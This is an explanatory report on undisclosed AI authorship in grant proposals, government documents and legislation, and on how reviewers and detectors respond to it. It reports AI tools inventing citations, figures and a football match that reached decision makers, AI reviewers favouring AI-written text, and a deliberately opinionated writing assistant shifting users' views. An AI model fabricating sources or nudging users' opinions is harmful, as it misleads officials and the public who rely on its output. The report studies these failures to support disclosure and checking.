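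Liu and colleagues call the preference a pro-AI bias, which assumes that the human panel was right. Nobody carried out the eight projects, so the AI reviewers could have noticed real strengths that the panel missed. The scoring guide asked for a logical structure and a precise list of tools, which LLMs produce readily. Other evidence is mixed. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which LLM reviewers rated LLM-written papers above human-written ones. It also cites Sharma, Joachims and Dean, who analysed real conference reviews. LLM-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards LLM-assisted papers, but the leniency disappeared once the analysis accounted for the quality of the papers.

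Even one AI reviewer on a panel could affect which proposals get funded. Suppose three people and an AI score each proposal, the funder averages the four scores, and the AI adds 0.9 points to anything an AI wrote. The average for an AI-written proposal then rises by a little over 0.2 points. If averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and 20% of human-written proposals reach the cutoff, about 35% of equally good AI-written ones would reach it. Human applicants would lose places because of a bias that none of the human reviewers shared. Some funders already restrict the use of AI in reviewing.

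### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

None of these scores measures whether a proposal would have worked. One pair of studies tested this, using a model that is now old.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in language technology to write one research idea each. They also built an LLM agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 rough ideas on each of the same topics, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them to find the best. An LLM then rewrote every idea, human or AI, in the same style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the human ideas from the AI ones, so the blinding was tighter than in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

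The 79 expert reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, giving them an average of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, since the writers on average placed them only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty and excitement, but barely with those for feasibility (0.10).

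Giving feasibility so little weight turned out to be a mistake. For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea to carry out. Nineteen of the ideas came from experts and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote it up as a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

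| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

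Luck may explain some of the fall. In the first study, the 24 AI ideas scored about half a point above the AI average for expected effectiveness, and the 19 human ideas scored about a quarter of a point below the human average. Scores that are high or low partly by chance tend to move back towards the average when measured again. This could account for perhaps 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the AI and human falls.

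The reviewers' comments suggest another reason. When they saw only an idea, many assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. After the experiments, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some AI ideas also included work that nobody could finish in three months. One included a plan to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to judge an LLM's answers, which a reviewer had specifically praised. The person who carried it out had to use an LLM as the judge instead. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way, but leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

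Hiding the origin of these ideas protected them from prejudice but also withheld useful evidence. A reviewer who knew that an idea came from this AI system, and knew how the system's ideas turned out, would have been right to expect less of it. That doesn't justify lowering expectations by the same amount for ideas from a 2026 model. Reviewers would need a similar record for that model, and models change faster than researchers can carry out projects.

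### LLM use in real grant applications

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied applications to two large US public funders of science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Two large universities gave them about 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF applications from 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones, which are normally confidential.

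The researchers estimated LLM use from the wording of each abstract. They took abstracts of grants that began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and write it out again. This told them how often each word appears in human sentences and in LLM-written ones. Their method treats a new abstract as a mixture of the two:

D = (1 − α)P + αQ

Here P is the pattern of words in human sentences, Q is the pattern in LLM-written sentences, D is the pattern in the abstract, and α is the share of its sentences that an LLM has modified. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of LLM-written ones. If it appears in 2% of the sentences under study, α is 25%, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. The actual calculation finds the α that best fits a long list of words.

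Estimated LLM use rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with estimated use near zero and the other with around 10% to 15%. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of funding, but there was no such link at NSF.

At both agencies, applications with more LLM use were less distinctive, meaning closer in content to what the agency had funded the year before. Among funded projects, a rise in LLM use from the 25th to the 75th percentile went with a fall in distinctiveness of about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH. Smoother wording doesn't seem to be the cause, because distinctiveness barely changed when GPT-3.5 rewrote the 2021 abstracts. But when the researchers estimated LLM use with text from Google's Gemini instead of GPT-3.5, the link with distinctiveness was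 no longer statistically significant.

These findings don't establish that using an LLM wins grants, as Qian and colleagues stress. They compared each investigator's applications with others by the same person, which controls for lasting differences in ability or reputation but not for why the person used an LLM on one application and not another. For example, a scientist might let ChatGPT draft a safe continuation of earlier work but write up a risky new idea by hand. If NIH funded the safe project and rejected the risky one, LLM use would be correlated with both success and low distinctiveness without having caused either.

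The NIH link also appears only in this within-person comparison. Without that comparison, the estimate is at most a third as large and indistinguishable from zero. People who applied only once add nothing to it, so the result depends on repeat applicants at two universities.

The researchers also don't know why the agencies differ. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that to the team's knowledge both rely on human reviewers. He suggests that reviewers may favour incremental projects that will reliably produce papers, and that LLMs help applicants match that preference. This is consistent with the finding that NIH projects with more LLM use produced about 5% more publications but no increase in highly cited ones.

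The method detects an LLM's wording, so it provides little evidence of who had the idea. The records also don't show which applicants disclosed using AI. But the results give no sign that NIH or NSF reviewers marked down abstracts that read as if an LLM had helped write them.

### How AI reviewers respond to an admission of AI use

In a study they call preliminary, Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers respond when an author admits using AI. They took 150 papers submitted to the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that requires a section on AI use, and changed only that section. Six AI reviewers rated the different versions on a scale from 0 to 10, producing 23,652 reviews.

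The statements ranged from no AI at all to a paper written entirely by AI. Those in between closely followed real ones.

| What the statement said AI did | Change in average rating, against "no AI" | Reviewers with a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | None |
| Wrote code and edited the text | −0.03 to +0.09 | None |
| Helped with design and analysis | −0.05 to +0.05 | None |
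| Planned and ran the experiments and drafted the paper, as an agent | −0.48 to +0.03 | Three of six |
| Did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | All six |

AI reviewers didn't detectably penalize authors for admitting to AI assistance, but some penalized them for admitting that an AI agent did most of the work. Each level of AI involvement had only one main wording, so the reviewers may have reacted to the wording rather than the level. For example, every admission of AI use said that the authors took responsibility, except the statement that AI did everything.

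To see how such a fall might affect acceptance, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer rates every paper and the top 27.4% get in. They took the accepted papers one at a time and changed the statement from "no AI" to the one about an agent. Because the reviewers aren't consistent, some papers would lose their place in any second review, so the researchers subtracted that share. For the three reviewers with a significant penalty, a further 8% to 18% of accepted papers lost their place because of the statement.

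The share of accepted papers lost to the agent statement depends heavily on how finely a reviewer scores. One of the six reviewers, a model called Jev, gives a probability for each of the form's six ratings. When the simulation used Jev's most likely rating, the agent statement removed an extra 13% of accepted papers. When it used the probability-weighted average of the ratings, the statement removed an extra 77%. With the average, many papers sat just above the cutoff, so a small drop in score pushed them below it.

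A loss of 8 to 18 percentage points in the chance of acceptance gives authors a strong motive not to disclose AI authorship. By the earlier formula, if the risk of exposure is 5%, the harm to an author from being caught would have to be 1.6 to 3.6 times the value of acceptance to make disclosure worthwhile.

Taken with Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that an AI reviewer could reward AI-written text and also penalise an author for disclosing that AI wrote it. The studies used different models and kinds of document, so nobody has shown both effects in one reviewer. But LLMs can be inconsistent in this way. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that eight models from 2024 expressed more trust in human experts than in algorithms. When the same models saw both track records and had to bet on one,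 they chose the algorithm too often, even when it had done worse.

### The missing experiment with human reviewers

Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a scientific paper. Liu and colleagues' panel guessed at authorship but never read such a statement. The closest evidence from real peer review comes from Sharma, Joachims and Dean, who found that human reviewers gave lower ratings to weak papers, but not to strong ones, when a detector found LLM text in them. Those reviewers may have been reacting to the careless work that often accompanies LLM text rather than to the use of an LLM.

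An experiment could settle the question by giving reviewers identical proposals with randomly assigned authorship statements. It would have to be large because reviewers disagree so much. When two committees independently reviewed 882 submissions to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. If the penalty for disclosed AI authorship were 0.21 standard deviations, the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found among consumers, researchers would need about 360 independent reviews of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

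Such an experiment should also vary what the statement says about checking. The Italian policymakers preferred AI summaries that experts had reviewed, and scientific reviewers might respond similarly to a statement that the applicant had traced every figure to its source.

### Scoring blind and revealing provenance before the decision

A funder can collect honest statements about AI use without letting them affect the first scores. Applicants tell the funder's staff what the AI did and how they checked its work. Reviewers score the plan without seeing these statements, and the staff record the scores. The panel then reads the statements before making its final decision, and gives a written reason if it moves a proposal up or down.

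Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences using AI reviewers require the statement but consider not passing it on to them. Similarly, reviewers in the follow-up by Si and colleagues scored the projects blind, but anyone who later published a project had to disclose whether the idea came from a person or an AI.

The main benefit of disclosing AI use only after shortlisting is that prejudice can affect fewer decisions. Suppose a funder shortlists 30 of 100 equally good applications and funds 20 of those, so each applicant has a 20% chance of a grant. If knowledge of AI use cuts an applicant's chance by a quarter at each stage, someone who discloses at the start has about an 11% chance. If the panel learns of it only after shortlisting, the chance is 15%. Disclosure still lowers the chance of a grant, but applicants have less reason to stay silent. The funder can also measure the penalty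 by comparing the rankings before and after the panel reads the disclosure statements.

Leysen and colleagues object to showing reviewers the statement at all. They ask whether a paper should score lower because a master's student, and not the professor, collected the data, and they argue that reviewers should examine the data and code themselves. That is a good argument for finished papers, but a proposal may have no data or code to examine because the work hasn't been done yet. Reviewers also have little time, and those in the 2024 study spent about half an hour on each idea. A panel can use that time better if it knows which figures came from an AI and which of those the applicant checked. It can also interview an applicant whose ability to do the work is in doubt.

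The procedure can't stop reviewers from guessing which proposals came from AI. Liu and colleagues' panel recognised most AI proposals from the text alone, and a reviewer who dislikes AI can act on that suspicion. The procedure also doesn't help with applicants who lie about using AI or leave it out of their statements. They avoid the penalty at the final stage too, which gives them an advantage over honest applicants.

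Blind scoring also doesn't remove AI reviewers' preference for AI text, since that preference appeared when no authorship was stated. A funder that uses AI reviewers would have to test them on human and AI proposals of known quality, or leave their scores out of the ranking. Human reviewers' first scores can mislead too, as they did for the AI ideas that failed in practice. By the time the panel learns that such an idea came from AI, it has already recorded a high score, and people are often reluctant to revise a judgement they have committed to.

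## How AI proposals reach decision makers under a person's name

When a decision maker asks what AI did in a proposal, the person presenting it may not know. They may have received the AI's text from someone who didn't mention that AI wrote it, so by the time of a vote, a chatbot's guess can look like an official's considered view.

### From the model to the vote

Suppose scooter-hire firms want a city to paint parking bays for scooters instead of capping the number of scooters. An employee of the firms' trade association asks a chatbot for a draft ordinance with supporting evidence. The draft includes the claim that painted bays cut pavement injuries by 18%, a figure the chatbot made up.

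Information about a claim's source is lost as soon as the model writes the sentence, because an LLM ordinarily can't be used to trace the sentence to particular training documents. A chatbot that searches the web can add links, though a linked page may not support the claim. The employee is in the best position to check, because they have the full conversation, can look for the injury study, and know that they asked only for evidence in favour of bays.

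The employee then pastes the draft onto the association's letterhead and emails it to a councillor's aide. The email leaves out the prompt, the links and any warnings from the chatbot. The aide can allow for the association's commercial interest and can ask to see the study, but has no particular reason to suspect that the study doesn't exist.

Next, the aide condenses the draft into a one-page briefing, in which the claim becomes "research shows an 18% fall in injuries". The aide may also leave out the association's name. The councillor trusts the aide, who has been right before, but could still ask where the number came from or send it to the city's transport department.

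When the bill comes to a vote, the other members see only a colleague's name on it. The council's lawyers examine whether the city may pass such a law, as they did in Porto Alegre, but that doesn't establish whether the injury figure is true. If the bill has an opponent, that person might check the figure.

Nobody in this example lied, but the council may still not learn about the chatbot. If each of the three people who pass the text on remembers to mention it 80% of the time, the council learns of it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If each remembers only half the time, that falls to one time in eight.

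Checking can fail for a similar reason. Suppose the employee, the aide, the councillor and a lawyer each have a 50% chance of catching the invented figure when they feel responsible for it. The figure would then get past all four only 6% of the time. If each assumes that somebody else has checked, and their chance of catching it falls to 10%, it would get through 66% of the time. Making one reviewer responsible for the facts helps much more than adding reviewers.

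### Knowing, unwitting and invented fronts

A human front is a person or organisation that presents an AI's proposal as their own. Rosário was a knowing front, since he had typed the prompt himself, while the councillor with the scooter bill is an unwitting one.

Knowing and unwitting fronts need different remedies. If a colleague asks whether AI wrote the bill, a knowing front has to admit it or lie, while an unwitting front will say no in good faith and probably sound convincing. A signed declaration that "I did not use AI" therefore won't identify unwitting fronts unless the signer also has to ask everyone who supplied material whether they used AI.

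Sometimes the person named as the author doesn't exist. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian campaign that invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to prepare pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the false names. The editors could have asked for a video call or a reference from another editor, which would have tested the writers' identities better than close reading of their prose.

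People are much less likely to suspect that words come from an AI when a real person says them face to face. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie showed this in *A Truly Human Interface* (2015) using an "echoborg", their term for a person who speaks a chatbot's words aloud as they arrive through an earpiece. They adapted the method from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who had people speak another person's words.

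In one of their three experiments, participants knew that they might be talking to a machine and had to judge whether they were. Hearing the words from a person made the chatbot seem more human, but it didn't fool people more often than text on a screen did. In another experiment, participants weren't told that a chatbot was involved. Only a small minority of those who met the echoborg sensed anything robotic about the conversation, while those who typed to the chatbot were much more likely to be suspicious.

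Chatbots in 2015 often gave irrelevant replies, so having a person speak them kept listeners from noticing how poor they were. Listeners would have far fewer flaws to notice in the replies of today's models. But these were small laboratory conversations, and the participants had no decision to make about what they heard. A committee that questions a witness about a budget for an hour has more chances to discover that the witness doesn't understand it. The results do suggest that slightly odd answers alone won't make a committee suspect AI if it has no other reason to.

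### Invented references in government documents

The best-documented risk is that a false claim passes through every stage unchecked. Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, collected five cases from 2025 and 2026 in which official or commissioned documents contained references that AI had apparently invented or garbled.

South Africa's case went furthest. According to *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the communications department published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, and the government withdrew it on 26 April. Article One, a civil rights group, had found that at least six of the 67 sources in the bibliography were fictitious. DLA Piper puts the share at 10% or more, which would mean at least seven.

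Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation", but that doesn't establish who used which tool. According to johanosteyn's blog post *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*, the draft had even passed through the Cabinet. Ministers don't normally check the footnotes in a draft policy, and they presumably took the department's word that somebody had. The Next Web quotes the chair of the parliamentary committee advising the department to "skip using ChatGPT this time" when it redrafts.

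The evidence of AI use varies across the other cases. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources that AI had made up. Researchers found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect. In the United States, the Make America Healthy Again initiative's May 2025 report on children's health cited studies that don't exist. Some of its web addresses contained "oaicite", a string that ChatGPT is known to leave behind. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours. The remaining two cases, in Australia and Canada, were reports that governments had bought from the consultancy Deloitte.

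A spot check would have had a good chance of exposing the South African list. The table gives the probability of finding at least one bad reference by looking up a random selection.

| References looked up | South African draft (6 bad of 67) | ENISA report (26 bad of 492) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 64% | 42% |
| 20 | 89% | 67% |

Looking up 20 references takes perhaps an hour or two. One bad reference is reason enough to send the document back, even though it doesn't show how many others are bad.

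An invented reference does harm by leading readers to believe there is evidence for a claim they won't check themselves. The policy itself may still be sound, and South Africa's plan for an AI ethics board might be sensible whatever its bibliography contains. A reviewer who only confirms that each cited title exists would miss another problem in the American report, which also contained wrong conclusions drawn from genuine studies.

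### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police gave a false claim from an AI tool to a body deciding a sensitive matter, and then denied having used AI. The body was Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on the licensing of events such as football matches. On 16 October 2025 it recommended, as the police had argued it should, that the Birmingham club Aston Villa give no tickets to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for the teams' match on 6 November.

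The recommendation drew heavy criticism, and the group's chair asked the police for a written report before another meeting on 24 October. That report listed a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the United Kingdom, but the two clubs had played no such match.

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) records contradictory accounts from within the force. The chief constable told Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that the force had not used AI to prepare its report, and told a committee of MPs the same on 6 January 2026. But another interviewee from the force told Cooke's team that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and described it as "an AI hallucination".

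The chief constable then apologised to the MPs. In a letter quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police apologise for using AI in dodgy dossier*, he said he had only just learned of Copilot's role. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, reports that the MPs accepted nobody had told him before he gave evidence, though others in the force knew. So the force's most senior officer had denied the use of AI to Parliament, apparently in good faith.

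The MPs' inquiry also traced claims other than the West Ham match to Copilot. Harris quotes their conclusion that "some of the key claims" about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Senior officers had repeated the inaccurate information in advisory group meetings and to the MPs. The MPs relied on confidential evidence to link the claims to Copilot, so outsiders can't easily tell which claims those were.

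It is unclear how much the AI's errors contributed to the ban. In Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026), the record of a Commons debate, the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, describes the West Ham match as one of the reasons cited for it. But the match appeared in a report written eight days after the group first recommended the ban, and Cooke found that the police had not repeated the report's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October. Cooke still thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. The group also intended to reconsider the whole issue on the basis of the written report, so the false match did reach people who still had a decision to make.

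AI isn't needed to explain many of the report's faults. It claimed that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli match in Paris. The British officer who spoke to them had thrown away his handwritten notes. Cooke concluded that the police had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans partly through confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing belief. That bias would also have made it easy for them to accept an invented match.

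The force had intelligence staff whose job was to prevent this, but it didn't put all the material through them, and the commander in charge of intelligence took no part in the report. Bradley asked why nobody had rung the Metropolitan Police to ask how the West Ham match had gone. She also told the Commons that the force had not yet authorised the use of AI. That may have made whoever used it less likely to say so. In August 2026 the IOPC, the police complaints watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member.

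### Twenty thousand comments against a clean-air rule

Decision makers also count how many people support a proposal. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, "an unusually high number" according to the district's spokesperson in Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*.

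The Los Angeles Times later traced those comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech reports that public records and the district's staff confirm this, and that public affairs consultant Matt Klink has taken credit for the campaign. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate AI* (2026) reports that when staff contacted some of the supposed senders, at least three replied that they had not written to the agency or knew nothing of the message.

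It is unclear whether the "AI-powered" platform wrote each letter or only chose whom to contact and sent out text that a person wrote. Planning Magazine, more careful than most accounts, reports that the platform "may have helped generate" the emails. Three denials prove that some comments were false, but they don't show whether there were a handful or thousands. No one knows whether the comments decided the vote, either. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, but members may have had other reasons for their votes. State lawmakers have asked California's attorney general to find out who was behind the campaign (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

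Campaigners have handed out prewritten letters for generations, and a resident who agrees to send one holds the opinion in it. A board that recognises a form letter can give it the same weight as a signature on a petition. AI can prevent the board from recognising form letters by wording each one differently, so that thousands of residents appear to have written their own. Using a resident's name without permission is a separate and much more serious wrong, and it is equally bad whether a person or an AI wrote the letter.

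An agency can test for impersonation with fairly little work. If 5% of 20,000 comments carried the names of people who never agreed to them, contacting 60 randomly chosen senders would have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, if they all replied. The test helps the board only if the agency does it before the vote.

### A research centre with a false director

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a body called the Social Research Center. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was an AI persona.

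The centre's local employees were real and, according to OpenAI's evidence, didn't know they were working for Russians. They did their research in good faith and produced most of what the centre published. Anyone who checked would have confirmed that these researchers existed and had done the work. The employees couldn't have disclosed the centre's real purpose because they didn't know it.

The Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to forge leaked documents and script fake recordings. In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, they released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who claimed the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. OpenAI rated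 the campaign's impact at five on a scale of one to six. Most such campaigns score one or two.

This is strong evidence that a front organisation can plant AI-scripted falsehoods that a government feels obliged to answer. It is weaker evidence about AI proposals, because the campaign mainly hid who controlled it. The operators claimed in internal reports that one of their stories had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament, but they had reason to exaggerate to their bosses. OpenAI thought these operations closely resembled those of "the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

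An earlier Russian front, the International Burke Institute, borrowed experts' credibility without employing them. It claimed to be an Israel-based community of experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that, as OpenAI noted, favoured Russia. Its list of affiliates included at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. A legislator's aide who received one of the institute's papers could have discovered the fraud by emailing any of the three.

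### Many sponsors and one model

The comment campaign made one client look like thousands of separate people. Something similar could happen without deceit if many officials consult the same chatbot and each takes the others' agreement as confirmation.

Suppose five city councils are each choosing between parking bays and another way of regulating scooters, and each asks an adviser who picks the better option 70% of the time. If the advisers work independently and all recommend bays, the odds that bays are better rise from even to (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to one, which is a probability of almost 99%. If all five passed on the same answer from the same model, their recommendations are no more evidence than one, and the probability is still 70%. A sixth council that followed the other five because they agreed would be far too confident.

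Real cases would fall between those extremes, since people phrase their questions differently and argue with the answers. LLM output does tend to be repetitive. Most of the research ideas in Si and colleagues' first study were duplicates, and grant applications with more LLM use tended to be less distinctive. A group of legislatures may already have mistaken one model's repeated output for a consensus, but that is conjecture. Such a mistake would be hard to spot, because the bills might contain the same number or policy option but no identical sentences.

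Councils could guard against it by asking each other how they arrived at a rule as well as what the rule is.

### Leanings that nobody chose

A model may also favour certain policies because of its training data or because its developer wanted it to. If the user doesn't notice and the sponsor doesn't know that a model was involved, nobody will correct for the bias.

There is experimental evidence that a biased AI writing assistant can influence both a text and the opinions of the person who signs it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some were given a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side.

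The researchers made that tilt deliberate and consistent, and an online post doesn't have to get through a committee. No one knows whether the milder leanings of commercial chatbots have changed any law. They would most likely affect details the sponsor hasn't thought about, such as the length of a deadline, the size of a fine or the options a briefing leaves out. A sponsor with firm views on the main question would probably notice if the draft contradicted them.

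Nobody could detect such a leaning from a single bill, because each recommendation looks reasonable alone. Suppose a neutral adviser would recommend the lighter of two penalties half the time, and a model recommends it 60% of the time. A researcher would need about 200 comparable drafts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but across 1,000 laws the model would have changed the penalty in about 100 from the heavier to the lighter. Researchers can run the same test on the model without waiting for the laws, as long as somebody discloses which model the drafters used.

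### Speechwriters, model bills and ghostwritten papers

Defenders of undisclosed AI drafting can fairly reply that politicians and scientists have long put their names to other people's words. Speechwriters draft politicians' speeches, and lobbyists write model bills that any legislator can introduce. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that, over eight years, legislators across the United States had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation. More than 2,100 of them had become law. Adriane Fugh-Berman's *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010) describes how the drug company Wyeth paid for articles favourable to its hormone therapy, and academics then signed them as authors.

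These practices are worse than asking a chatbot in one respect, because they hide a client's involvement. Wyeth had a product to sell, and readers of the articles didn't know the company was behind them. A councillor who asks a chatbot for a bill about water meters has no such client.

AI is much cheaper than a human ghostwriter. Trade associations could always afford a lawyer to adapt a model bill for each state, and now a tenants' group with no money can have a bill drafted too. This benefits people who had no ghostwriter before, but the low price also makes it easy to flood a council or a regulator with text.

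Large campaigns of fake comments predate LLMs. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules were fake. The people responsible used ordinary software, and much of the text was repetitive, which helped investigators to group it. The more important change is that large campaigns have become harder to recognise, because an LLM can write each comment afresh.

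A mistake in a model bill also spreads to every state that copies it, just as a chatbot's mistake might. But the journalists could find those 10,000 bills because each one shared wording with a known original. Bills from a chatbot may repeat the same flaw in different words, with no original to compare them to.

A sponsor is answerable for a bill whether a lobbyist or a chatbot drafted it, but if a chatbot did, the sponsor has nobody to ask for the reasons behind it. A lobbyist who is asked where a figure in a model bill came from may have a file, and will at least remember whether there was a study. A chatbot asked the same question in a new conversation will generate a new answer, which may be a plausible invention.

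Good records can supply much of the missing information. OpenAI worked out how the Russian centre operated largely from what its operators had typed into ChatGPT. Most investigators never learn that much about a human ghostwriter. If the trade association's employee saved the scooter conversation and sent it with the draft, the aide would see that the 18% figure came with no source before anyone presented it as a research finding.

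## How common undisclosed AI text is and how well it can be detected

Nobody can count hidden AI proposals directly, so researchers estimate how much of a collection of texts reads like an LLM's work and compare that with how many authors say they used one. In parliaments and scientific journals, estimated AI use is far higher than disclosed use, although the estimates depend on how often the detection method is wrong.

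### Statements and motions in two parliaments

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, searched for LLM writing in 4,209 texts from the UK Parliament and 13,565 from the Swedish one, dating from 2021 to April 2026. To build a detector, they took 1,400 older texts from each country, written between 2014 and 2020. Google's Gemini summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full version from the summary alone, to imitate a politician giving a chatbot a few key points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote half of the UK versions they used. They then trained one classifier for each language to distinguish the originals from the LLM versions by their words and pairs of words.

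The researchers ran the classifiers on each whole text and then on each paragraph, counting a text if at least one paragraph looked LLM-written.

| UK year | Any paragraph flagged | Whole text flagged | Swedish session | Any paragraph flagged | Whole text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4% | 0.1% | | | |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 2021–22 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 2022–23 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
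| 2024 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 2023–24 | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 0.2% | 2024–25 | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| 2026, to April | 15.5% | 2.1% | 2025–26 | 9.4% | 6.5% |

The earliest period for each country gives the false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a flag on a text from 2021 is almost certainly a mistake. The whole-text method made one such mistake in each country. The paragraph method made more, partly because a typical UK text has about a dozen paragraphs and each one can be wrongly flagged.

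These mistakes matter most for the UK total. Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026), a press release about the study, reports 243 UK texts with AI content. If the classifier wrongly flagged human-written texts at its 2021 rate throughout, about 95 of these were false alarms. The latest figures are more reliable because a larger share of the flagged texts are real cases. Allowing for false alarms lowers the UK figure for 2026 from 15.5% to about 13%, and the Swedish figure for 2025–26 from 9.4% to about 8.5%. The classifiers must also miss some AI text, especially text that a person has rewritten, so the true shares could be higher.

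The best evidence is the 6.5% of Swedish motions flagged when each was assessed as a whole, because that method produces hardly any false alarms. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* puts the session's total at about 3,000 motions, so around 200 were largely written or heavily edited by an LLM. The equivalent UK figure of 2.1% covers only four months and probably represents about half a dozen texts.

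Suvanto and colleagues also searched every text for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and read the matches. They found no disclosures in either country. A politician could have disclosed AI use elsewhere, but someone reading only the text would not have known about it.

The UK texts are written statements from Hansard, the official record, and a House of Commons standing order provides for ministers to make them. According to UK Parliament's *Written ministerial statements*, ministers normally use them to put the day-to-day business of government on record, such as statistics or a response to an inquiry. Civil servants probably draft many of them. News reports often misdescribe these texts. The headline of Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) refers to speeches and laws, which the study didn't examine, and Holyrood's *AI use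 is on the up by MPs* (2026) attributes the trend to MPs in general. Even the paper sometimes calls the UK statements motions. The Swedish motions are proposals from members of parliament, so they are much closer to Rosário's bill.

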